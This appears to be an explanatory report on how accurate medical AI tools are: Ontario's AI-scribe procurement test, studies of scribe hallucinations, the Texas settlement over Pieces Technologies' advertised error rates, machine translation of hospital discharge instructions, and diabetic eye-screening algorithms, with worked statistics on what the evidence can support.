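Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and the vendors submitted the notes their scribes produced. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, which had helped design the process, checked whether the notes were accurate and complete. The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained at least one kind of error.

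| Problem in the notes | Vendors affected, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Hallucinated content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missing mental-health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missing mental-health details in both tests | 6 |

The hallucinations included blood tests and a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Some notes also contained "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings.

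This was a procurement test, not a measurement of error rates in clinics. The table counts vendors, so "12 of 20" doesn't mean that 60% of notes had the wrong drug. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and between 12 and 24 (30% to 60%) had the wrong drug. Eleven vendors missed mental health details in one note and six in both, which makes 23 of 40 notes, or 58%. These rates cover only two conversations, so one unclear drug name in one recording could explain why all 12 vendors recorded the wrong drug.

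Two notes per vendor are also too few to separate good scribes from bad ones. A scribe that makes a serious error in half of its notes will produce two notes without one a quarter of the time. The test is much better evidence that errors were common across the industry than that one product was worse than another.

The errors had little influence on which vendors won approval, because accuracy carried only 20 of the 530 available points.

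| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| All criteria | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points overall to pass, with no minimum for accuracy, and a presence in Ontario was worth about eight times as many points as accurate notes. The average approved vendor would still have passed with a zero for accuracy, scoring 393 points.

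Supply Ontario also let vendors generate the notes offline, without a live demonstration. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General pointed out that they could have processed the recordings several times or altered the results. If a vendor submitted the best of several attempts, its scribe would look more accurate than it is in practice, because a doctor normally gets one draft. The agency asked vendors to describe their controls for bias but didn't ask for test results, so it had no evidence on whether the scribes worked well with different accents.

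### Replies from the province and from doctors

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying that its mandatory and technical criteria together already weighted them appropriately. This is hard to accept for accuracy, because in the first, mandatory stage vendors only attested that their own products met the requirements. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum thresholds in future, but the only purpose it gave was to emphasise security and privacy controls. It also agreed to require bias test results, but promised only to "consider" live demonstrations.

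The provincial ministry responsible for the government's AI strategy accepted all five recommendations addressed to it, but none of its replies dealt with scribes.

*AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reported in August that doctors had two objections to the audit. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped to develop a scribe in Alberta, said that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had become much more accurate since. Li and others also said that the audit did not account for the doctor's duty to check every note. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared this checking to correcting a medical student's notes. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, said that one draft recorded a patient as abstaining from alcohol when the patient had two drinks a week, and that review had caught the error.

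OntarioMD told doctors to review their notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended adding a confirmation step, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether it was feasible.

The Auditor General cited England as an example of stricter rules. In April 2025 NHS England told hospitals and health professionals to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the UK's medicines and devices regulator. Sixteen months later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, had found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong. If these reports are right, the guidance had not led to the checks that the Auditor General hoped Ontario would copy.

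### Are newer scribes accurate enough?

Fox and colleagues' test is relevant to Li's first objection because they collected their 565 notes from the three scribes in June and August 2026, mostly in August. AI models proposed possible errors, two models from different developers tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one proposed error survived this check in 31.3% of notes. The share was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, although A had an easier task because of its transcripts.

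The scribes still made medication errors. One note halved a paracetamol dose, and another replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with the blood-pressure drug nifedipine. The results can't show how much scribes have improved since the Ontario test, because the conversations and the standard of judgement were different. They do show that scribes continued to record wrong drugs and invented findings after 2024.

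The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues took about a fifth of the notes and had a model judge the same proposed errors under two sets of instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of the errors when told to reject any it could reasonably explain away, and 79.0% under a more lenient instruction. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in this sample contained an error, depending on the standard.

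Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing the models' results. One, a co-author, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and the other, who was independent of the study, upheld all 12. They also considered all 13 rejected errors in these samples genuine. This could mean that the strict standard misses many real errors, or that clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake.

The test conditions probably inflated the rate somewhat, because the scribes had no patient records and so lacked names and other details that a hospital's system might supply. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate from 31.3% to 24.8%. The study involved no real patients, and 57 of the consultations used actors, so it was an independent benchmark rather than a field audit. Fox lists an affiliation with a company, Composo, but the study didn't evaluate any of its authors' products.

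Human notes contain errors too, so a scribe's error rate alone doesn't show whether it makes records worse. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's own study in which 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits contained hallucinations, a difference of 11 percentage points. RT Magazine described a larger study by the US Veterans Health Administration, which compared 11 scribes with 18 clinicians on recordings of standardised visits. The AI notes were consistently lower in quality, and the study recommended using scribes only for drafts that a clinician then edits.

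### Errors in real visits, before and after editing

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied real visits at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits.

| Finding in the draft | Share of 356 notes |
| --- | --- |
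| Accidental omission | 18% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
| Real but irrelevant or misattributed information | 9.3% |
| Error with a serious or imminent risk of harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |
| No concerns | 68% |

Potentially serious errors appeared in 19 of the 356 notes, or about 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 8%). They included a wrong medication dose and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. If the sample was representative, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with such errors in two months.

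These figures come closer to a deployment error rate than the Ontario results, but the physicians were volunteer early adopters. They judged the drafts against their memory of the visit rather than a recording, typically about four hours after the visit. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds. Physicians may well have missed subtle errors, particularly omissions, if they had forgotten the detail.

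Taylor and colleagues didn't count the errors that remained after editing, but they obtained the vendor's editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rated drafts, about 0.8% of all notes (14.9% × 5.3%), or one in 125, would have gone into the record unedited with a serious error. The true share of final notes with a serious error could be lower, because physicians had less reason to edit good drafts, or higher, because a physician can edit one sentence and overlook an error in the next.

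*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 encounters and found that edits most often concerned facts such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Edits to language style were less common (7.2%). Some edits added specialist detail rather than fixing an error, so the number of edits is a poor measure of the number of errors.

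*For the record*, a review of clinical documentation software, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition, an older technology. This supports the doctors' argument that review matters a great deal, but notes from AI scribes are harder to check because a reviewer can see a misheard word on the page but not a symptom that the software left out. Sorin and Klang (2026) make this point about omissions in *AI Scribe Safety* and add that other clinicians and AI tools may copy an error from a signed note into later records. They want researchers to follow errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note to the patient's later care.

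Careful review also takes some of the time that scribes are supposed to save. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Glauser mentions a study of five US academic medical centres in which scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight hours of patient care. A few extra minutes of checking per patient could easily cancel that saving, so doctors have a reason to check less thoroughly once they trust the software.

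### The Texas agreement with Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises hospital patients' care and drafts notes in their electronic records. The software is similar to a scribe and carries a similar risk of inventing clinical facts. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, or one in 1,000 summaries. The company later advertised a severe rate below one in 100,000. It also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same figure as one in 100,000.

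In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an agreement with Pieces Technologies over the accuracy figures it had advertised. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Paxton's office alleged the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software.

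Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. It also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which, it told Healthcare Dive, didn't mention the safety of its products. There was no financial penalty. For five years, though Pieces can ask to end the agreement after one, the company must:

- define any accuracy metric that it uses in marketing and disclose how it calculated the figure
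- tell current and future customers about known uses of its products that could cause harm
- inform its directors and employees of the agreement and submit to compliance monitoring.

Paxton's office published no error rate of its own and didn't respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. So the case doesn't establish how often the software hallucinated, or even that the advertised figure was wrong. A hospital could have asked how many summaries Pieces had checked, since supporting a claimed rate of one in 100,000 takes a very large sample.

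### How many notes would support the claim?

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For p = 1/100,000, n is 299,572, so reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If they find any, they would have to check more.

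| Severe hallucinations found | Summaries needed to support "below 1 in 1,000" | Summaries needed to support "below 1 in 100,000" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |

An ordinary study could therefore have tested the 2023 claim, but the later one required 300,000 reviews. At five minutes per summary, these would take one physician 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Pieces had enough summaries to review, having generated more than 5.4 million by the time of the agreement. At the advertised limit, up to 54 of those would contain a severe hallucination, compared with up to 5,400 at the 2023 limit.

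Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it selected summaries at random, used a second AI system to check them against the medical records and flag possible severe hallucinations, and had a physician review the flagged summaries. This is a sensible way to find errors with less work, but the resulting rate omits every hallucination the second system missed. If that system catches a share s of severe hallucinations, a clean result requires about 3 / (p × s) summaries, or 600,000 if s is 50%.

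If nobody knows s, the share of errors that the second system flags, even millions of screened summaries can't support the claim. Pieces could estimate s by planting known errors in summaries and counting how many the second system flags, although planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones its software makes. Physicians could instead read a random sample of the summaries that the system cleared, but because errors are so rare, they would again need a very large sample to find any.

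## Machine translation: claims of human parity and errors in hospital instructions

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its software could translate news from Chinese into English as well as people do. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields et al., 2025) tested another Microsoft translation product at Seattle Children's Hospital. When the product translated instructions for patients' families into Chinese, 52% of the passages contained an error that could affect the child's care. Both results can be true because the software, the direction of translation and the texts were all different. But a hospital that relied on the 2018 claim would have badly underestimated the risk of errors.

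### Scoring a translation

A sentence usually has many correct translations, so scorers can't just count the words that differ from a reference, as they do in speech recognition. BLEU, a metric that IBM researchers introduced in 2002, measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. Let p₁ be the share of the translation's single words that also appear in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four. Then

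BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where B is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

Suppose the reference translation is "Take one tablet by mouth twice a day with food", and the software writes "once" instead of "twice". Nine of the ten words still match, as do 7 of 9 two-word sequences, 5 of 8 three-word sequences and 3 of 7 four-word sequences. The BLEU score is 0.66 out of 1, although the patient would take half the dose. "Take one pill orally two times daily with meals" is correct, but it scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Developers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some extremes, but a wrong dose still lowers the score only slightly.

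Newer metrics, such as COMET, are neural networks trained on past human ratings. They predict the rating a person would give a translation, based on the source sentence and usually a reference translation. They handle paraphrases better than older metrics, but measures of meaning can also miss small, dangerous changes. Lammert (2026), in *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, describes a University of Colorado study that compared BLEU and three other automated metrics with clinicians' reviews of Spanish translations. One of the four metrics compared meanings instead of words. The metrics frequently missed wrong medication instructions, missing advice on when to return to hospital, and errors of negation, such as "do not take with food" for "take with food".

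Human raters usually score a translation's adequacy (how much of the source text's information it preserves) and its fluency, or they mark each error and grade its severity. They may see one sentence at a time or the whole document. Rating single sentences is simpler, but the rater can't tell whether a pronoun refers to the right person or whether a name is translated the same way throughout.

### Microsoft's parity claim and two replies

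Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed human parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018). They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers compared each translation with the Chinese original, one sentence at a time. By this definition, Microsoft's best systems matched professional translations the company had commissioned.

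Under this definition, parity is easier to reach when the test is small or the raters are inconsistent, because a real difference is then harder to detect. Medical researchers often use a non-inferiority test instead. They choose the largest difference they would tolerate and accept the new method only if the confidence interval rules out anything worse.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translations and the human ones.

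| | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

On adequacy, the translators slightly preferred the machine's translations of single sentences, but this preference was not statistically significant. Their preference for the human translations of whole documents was statistically significant. On fluency, they preferred the human translations for both single sentences and whole documents.

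Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test set were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it is easier to translate. For the sentences originally written in Chinese, raters significantly preferred the human translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than non-experts did.

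Microsoft's result was accurate for its own test, but it depended on crowd workers rating isolated sentences, many of which were unusually easy. In the four-part gap, the translated source sentences affect the inputs term, and the choice of raters and the lack of context affect the measure term.

### WMT and current claims

Microsoft's test set came from WMT, an annual conference with a shared task in which many teams translate the same texts. The task used to cover only news, but it now aims to test a wide range of languages, subjects and genres, and people evaluate the results (WMT, 2026). In 2025 the organisers compared 60 systems, provided whole documents, deliberately chose difficult texts and hired professional raters. These changes address much of the criticism from 2018, although people rated the output for only half of the language pairs.

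*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) presented an automatic ranking before the human ratings were ready, and warned that it might favour systems that re-rank their own output. These systems produce several translations and use an automated metric to pick one. If the ranking uses a similar metric, they benefit from that metric's mistakes as well as from any real improvement. The organisers therefore said the human ranking would replace the automatic one. In September 2025, about two months before the official results, the Chinese company Tencent reported that its system had come first in 30 of 31 language pairs.

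Teams still use this technique. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) generated several translations of each passage in all 23 of the task's translation directions. Language models then compared them in pairs and voted for the best. This may well improve the translations, but only independent human ratings can show by how much.

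The title of *Hy-MT3* (2026) calls Tencent's current models "More Accurate, Robust and Practical" for translation "in the Wild". That claim is broad, whereas a hospital would need the error rate for each language it uses, on the kind of text its own doctors write.

### The test at Seattle Children's Hospital

Martos and colleagues took 34 discharge instructions that a hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024 to tell families how to care for a child after leaving. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into Spanish, Vietnamese, simplified Chinese and Somali. The hospital had preferred Azure to a large language model partly because its informatics staff worried about hallucinations.

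The team divided the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Two other professional translators per language scored each section without being told who or what had translated it. They used five-point scales for fluency, adequacy, meaning and error severity. On the severity scale, 1 meant that an error would harm the patient, 2 that it would impair care and 3 that it would delay care. Martos and colleagues counted all three as clinically impactful. In one example, an instruction to check the position of a feeding tube became one to check a "test tube". In another, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry".

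The table gives the share of sections, and of whole documents, with at least one clinically impactful error.

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Documents, AI | Documents, professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82.4% | 38.2% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97.1% | 32.4% |

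In Spanish, the AI and the professionals each made impactful errors in 10 sections, but the AI's errors affected eight documents and the professionals' affected four. That difference was not statistically significant, though with 34 documents the study could easily have missed a real one. Human translation is also an imperfect standard, since more than half of the professionals' Chinese documents contained an impactful error.

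An average over the four languages would be a poor guide for most families. The AI made impactful errors in 283 of 592 translated sections, or 48%, which is close to the rates for Chinese and Vietnamese but about seven times the Spanish rate and half the Somali rate. Weighting the average by how often a hospital translates into each language can make it even more misleading. If 85% of a hospital's translations were into Spanish and 5% into each of the other languages, the overall rate would be about 15%, close to the professionals' unweighted average of 13%, even though 92% of Somali sections would still contain an impactful error.

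Different raters scored each language, so the exact differences between languages are uncertain. Comparisons between AI and professional translations within a language are more reliable because the same person scored both versions of an instruction. Hospital staff tried to improve the software by giving it translated education materials, including 1,917 documents in Spanish and 216 in Chinese. Only the Vietnamese version improved, and the vendor didn't offer this option for Somali.

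### From accurate sentences to accurate documents

Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, but were less accurate in Russian. The potential for clinical harm was 6% or less. Khoong's earlier poster on the project, *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, covered 50 real instructions. GPT translated 94.6% of sentences accurately into Chinese, and Google Translate 89.5%.

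A system that translates 90% of sentences correctly can still make errors in most documents, because errors accumulate across sentences, as they do in speech transcripts. If errors are independent, 52% of seven-sentence documents will contain at least one (1 − 0.9⁷). The median instruction in Seattle had 243 words, or about 16 sentences of 15 words each, and on the same assumption 81% of documents that long will contain an error. Most of these errors may be harmless, so the share of documents with a harmful error could be far lower.

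The Seattle results allow a rough check on the assumption of independence. The instructions averaged 4.35 sections each, so the formula predicts impactful errors in 26% of the AI's Spanish documents, 90% of its Vietnamese ones and 96% of its Chinese ones. The actual figures were 23.5%, 82.4% and 88.2%. The predictions are somewhat high, partly because the documents varied in length and long ones contained many of the errors, but they are much closer to the actual figures than the error rates per section are.

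### How far other hospital tests agree

Results for Spanish are consistently good. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, cites a study that found GPT-4o's Spanish translations of pediatric instructions comparable to professional ones. A small pilot, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found Claude Sonnet's translations clinically acceptable but recommended more testing before live use.

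Machine translation often makes more errors in languages with less online text. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (2024), by Ryan Brewster and colleagues, compared both tools with professional services on 20 standardised instructions. According to Martos and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind used bilingual physicians or volunteers as raters, who scored adequacy, fluency, meaning and severity. In Spanish and Portuguese, the tools performed about as well as the professionals. In Haitian Creole, however, potentially significant errors affected 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations, 23.3% of Google's and 8.3% of the professionals', according to Medical Xpress' *Machine translations similar to professionals for Spanish, Portuguese discharge instructions* (2024). Standardised instructions are also tidier than the notes doctors write for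 individual patients, so error rates in everyday use may be higher.

In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. An emergency physician wrote four instructions of 65 to 109 words, based on real ones. For each language, one of the hospital's professional translators rated every version without knowing which tool had produced it. The table shows the mean score out of 5 for adequacy, fluency, meaning and severity combined.

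| Language | ChatGPT-4 | Copilot | Google Translate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albanian | 3.75 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 3.94 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Vietnamese | 3.69 | 3.63 | 3.69 |

Only the Albanian scores differed significantly. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian instructions and one of the four Portuguese ones. In some translations, the "dates" of a pregnancy became appointments, and the abbreviation "PCP", for the patient's regular doctor, stayed in English. None of the Vietnamese translations were rated harmful, and none of ChatGPT-4's were in any language. But ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations, and even a tool that produced harmful translations 22% of the time would have a 5% chance of producing none in 12. The study had no human translations for comparison.

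The evidence conflicts most for Chinese. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4o and Google Translate with professional medical interpreters on 53 real instructions, with the doctors' spelling and grammar mistakes left in. Both tools were non-inferior on all four scales in Chinese, and on all but fluency in Spanish and Portuguese. Clinically significant errors were not significantly more common in the machine translations, and the raters often mistook them for professional work.

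The allowed difference in this study was 0.5 points on each five-point scale, compared with 0.2 in the study by Martos and colleagues. The Chinese translations in Seattle would have failed on all four scales at 0.5 as well, so the looser margin doesn't explain the disagreement. The choice of software is a more likely explanation. The human standard may also have differed. Wu and colleagues note that medical translators specialise in written text and interpreters in speech, so interpreters may have been easier to match.

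Google Translate's Chinese has also improved. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) found 81% of its Chinese sentences accurate, compared with 89.5% in the later poster. Most of the chatbots in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so hospitals should use the figures to decide which languages to check first rather than to estimate error rates for current products.

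### Professional linguists editing the machine's draft

A hospital can also have a linguist correct the machine's translation before sending it out. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with GPT-4o alone and with professional translation from scratch. The study used 20 real texts averaging 75 words, in six languages. Twelve linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers scored the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

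The edited GPT-4o translations were usually at least as good as the professional ones. In Armenian, overall quality averaged 2.4 for GPT-4o alone, 3.6 for professional translation and 3.9 for the edited drafts. Across all languages, raters preferred the edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional version 28.4%. GPT-4o alone did roughly as well as the professionals in Spanish and Bengali, although Bengali is generally considered underrepresented online. A hospital therefore can't predict a tool's quality just from how common a language is online.

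Editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, while translating from scratch took 16.8. The saving was smallest in Armenian, where editing took 11.2 minutes and translating took 13.0, probably because GPT-4o's drafts needed a lot of correction.

The Somali results are more worrying. GPT-4o's drafts were again among the worst, but linguists spent only 3.9 minutes editing each one, compared with 21.0 minutes for a new translation. Raters scored the edited Somali versions below the professional ones for adequacy and fluency, but about the same for meaning and severity. The editors may have accepted too much of the draft, as doctors can when they review an AI scribe's note. The study has too few texts and editors to show whether they did, and agreement between raters was only moderate in most languages.

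### The US rule on human review

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under regulations that the US Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

- accuracy is essential
- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
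- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions usually meet at least one of these conditions. In 2025 President Trump revoked an older executive order on access for people with limited English, but this did not amend the Section 1557 regulations. Wu and colleagues still cited the review requirement as binding in 2026. In the UCSF Action Research Center interview *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong says people interpret the rules with some flexibility, but that the rules don't allow machine translation alone for critical communication.

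The regulation requires review but sets no maximum error rate. A hospital could comply even if its reviewers were careless, so it would still need to check a sample of the edited translations to know how accurate they are.

### What happens after patients receive a translation

Several of these studies used real hospital documents, which are more realistic inputs than the text in a news benchmark. But the researchers translated the documents for the study, and no family acted on the translations. When raters classify an error as harmful, they are predicting what a patient would do. A parent might notice that "test tube" makes no sense and call the hospital, or might follow a fluent but wrong instruction.

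There is almost no evidence about patient outcomes. Khoong says in the interview that no studies yet show an effect of machine translation on the quality of care. Briva-Iglesias criticises evaluations that measure the quality of the text but not whether patients understand it and act correctly. A field audit would require sampling translations that a hospital had sent, asking patients to explain them, and tracking medication mistakes and return visits.

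Such an audit would also need a realistic comparison, because many patients get no professional translation. In *Unveiling the gaps*, a study of emergency department discharges, patients who preferred a language other than English received instructions in that language 55% of the time. Wu and colleagues cite another study that put the figure at 8%. Khoong argues that researchers should therefore compare the risk of a bad translation with the risk of giving patients only English instructions.

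When no translator is available, a machine translation into Spanish is probably better than English instructions alone. The case for machine translation into Somali is much weaker, given the results in Seattle. A family that can't read an English page at least knows to ask for help, but may not realise it needs help if a translation is wrong. In 2019, Khoong and colleagues recommended that hospitals give patients the English text alongside the machine translation, with a warning that the translation may contain errors.

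## Diabetic eye screening: developer results and tests in three health systems

Screening programmes for diabetic eye disease keep large archives of photographs that people have already graded, so researchers can run several vendors' products on the same photographs and compare the results. This is much harder with clinical notes or translations. Teams have done it with photographs from the United States, England and Tanzania, and the products' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 99%. Much of that spread comes from how each team treated mild disease and photographs that were too poor to read.

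### Finding disease in retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults, but early treatment can often prevent sight loss. Screening programmes photograph patients' retinas every year or two, and trained graders look for signs such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the vessels. The grades run from no retinopathy through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. Graders also look for maculopathy, damage to the centre of the retina.

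Referable retinopathy is retinopathy that warrants referral to an eye specialist, and health systems use different thresholds for it. Many refer patients with moderate or worse retinopathy. The English programme also refers mild retinopathy if there is maculopathy, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) refers any retinopathy.

Some patients' photographs cannot be graded because of cataracts, small pupils or bad lighting. A careful programme examines these patients another way, since nobody can tell from the photograph whether they have the disease.

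### Google's 2016 study and the first authorised system

In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google published results for an algorithm trained on more than 128,000 graded photographs. One review, *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, gives its sensitivity as 90.3% and its specificity as 98.1%. Another, *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, gives a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93%. Software of this kind usually scores each photograph and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so both pairs of figures could describe the same algorithm.

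In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to detect retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the photographs. In a trial with 900 participants at ten primary-care sites, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Diagnosis of Retinal Diseases*, it had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 87% on Messidor-2, a public set of photographs. It therefore missed 12.8% of cases in the trial, four times the 3.2% it missed on the benchmark. A stricter threshold in the trial may explain part of the difference, because specificity was higher there.

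Both developers' results probably also benefited from the choice of images. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) lists the Google study and the IDx-DR trial among those that processed or removed lower-quality images. It also cites the IDx-DR trial as an example of research that excluded ungradable images or patients with other eye diseases. A clinic can't exclude these patients and has to decide what to do with them.

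### Google's software in Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used Google's software in 11 clinics in Thailand. Most of the researchers worked at Google. Before the software arrived, nurses usually emailed photographs to an eye specialist in batches and waited one to two weeks for results. The software could give a result during the appointment.

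MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also needed an internet connection to process each image, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to 10 patients in the first two hours.

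During the study, Google changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside patients' medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring all of these patients (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This avoided some unnecessary journeys, but the software needed more help from specialists than one would expect from its accuracy figures.

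How rejected images affect those figures depends on how testers score the rejections. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have referable retinopathy, and the software rejects the photographs of 200 people, 30 of whom have the disease. Among the other 800, it flags 63 of the 70 with the disease and clears 657 of the 730 without it.

| Treatment of the 200 rejected patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
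| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 63 / 70 = 90% | 657 / 730 = 90% |
| Count them as referrals | 93 / 100 = 93% | 657 / 900 = 73% |
| Count them as having no result | 63 / 100 = 63% | 657 / 900 = 73% |

A vendor that excludes the rejected patients can publish 90% for both. If all 200 attend a second appointment, the software misses few cases but creates many unnecessary visits. If none attend, 37 of the 100 people with the disease go undetected. A useful accuracy report would therefore state how many patients were rejected and what happened to them.

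Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a study of the software's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For vision-threatening retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who reviewed the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 95.5%.

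This is good evidence that the software was accurate on real patients, although Google helped pay for the study and several Google employees were authors. The study excluded people who already had a diagnosis of severe disease, which is reasonable because they need a specialist anyway. Of the patients in the study, 31.5% received a referral for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. A programme that adopts the software needs enough specialists to see these patients, even if the software reads every clear photograph correctly.

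### Seven algorithms on US veterans' photographs

Lee and colleagues tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, taken between 2006 and 2018. One algorithm had FDA approval, and all seven had regulatory approval somewhere or were already in clinical use. Each company supplied a computer with its software locked. The software processed every image regardless of quality and had no access to the human grades.

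Against the VA's original grades, the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) note in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* that these results were worse than the vendors' own. At the vendors' request, Lee and colleagues labelled the algorithms A to G and didn't reveal which company had made each one.

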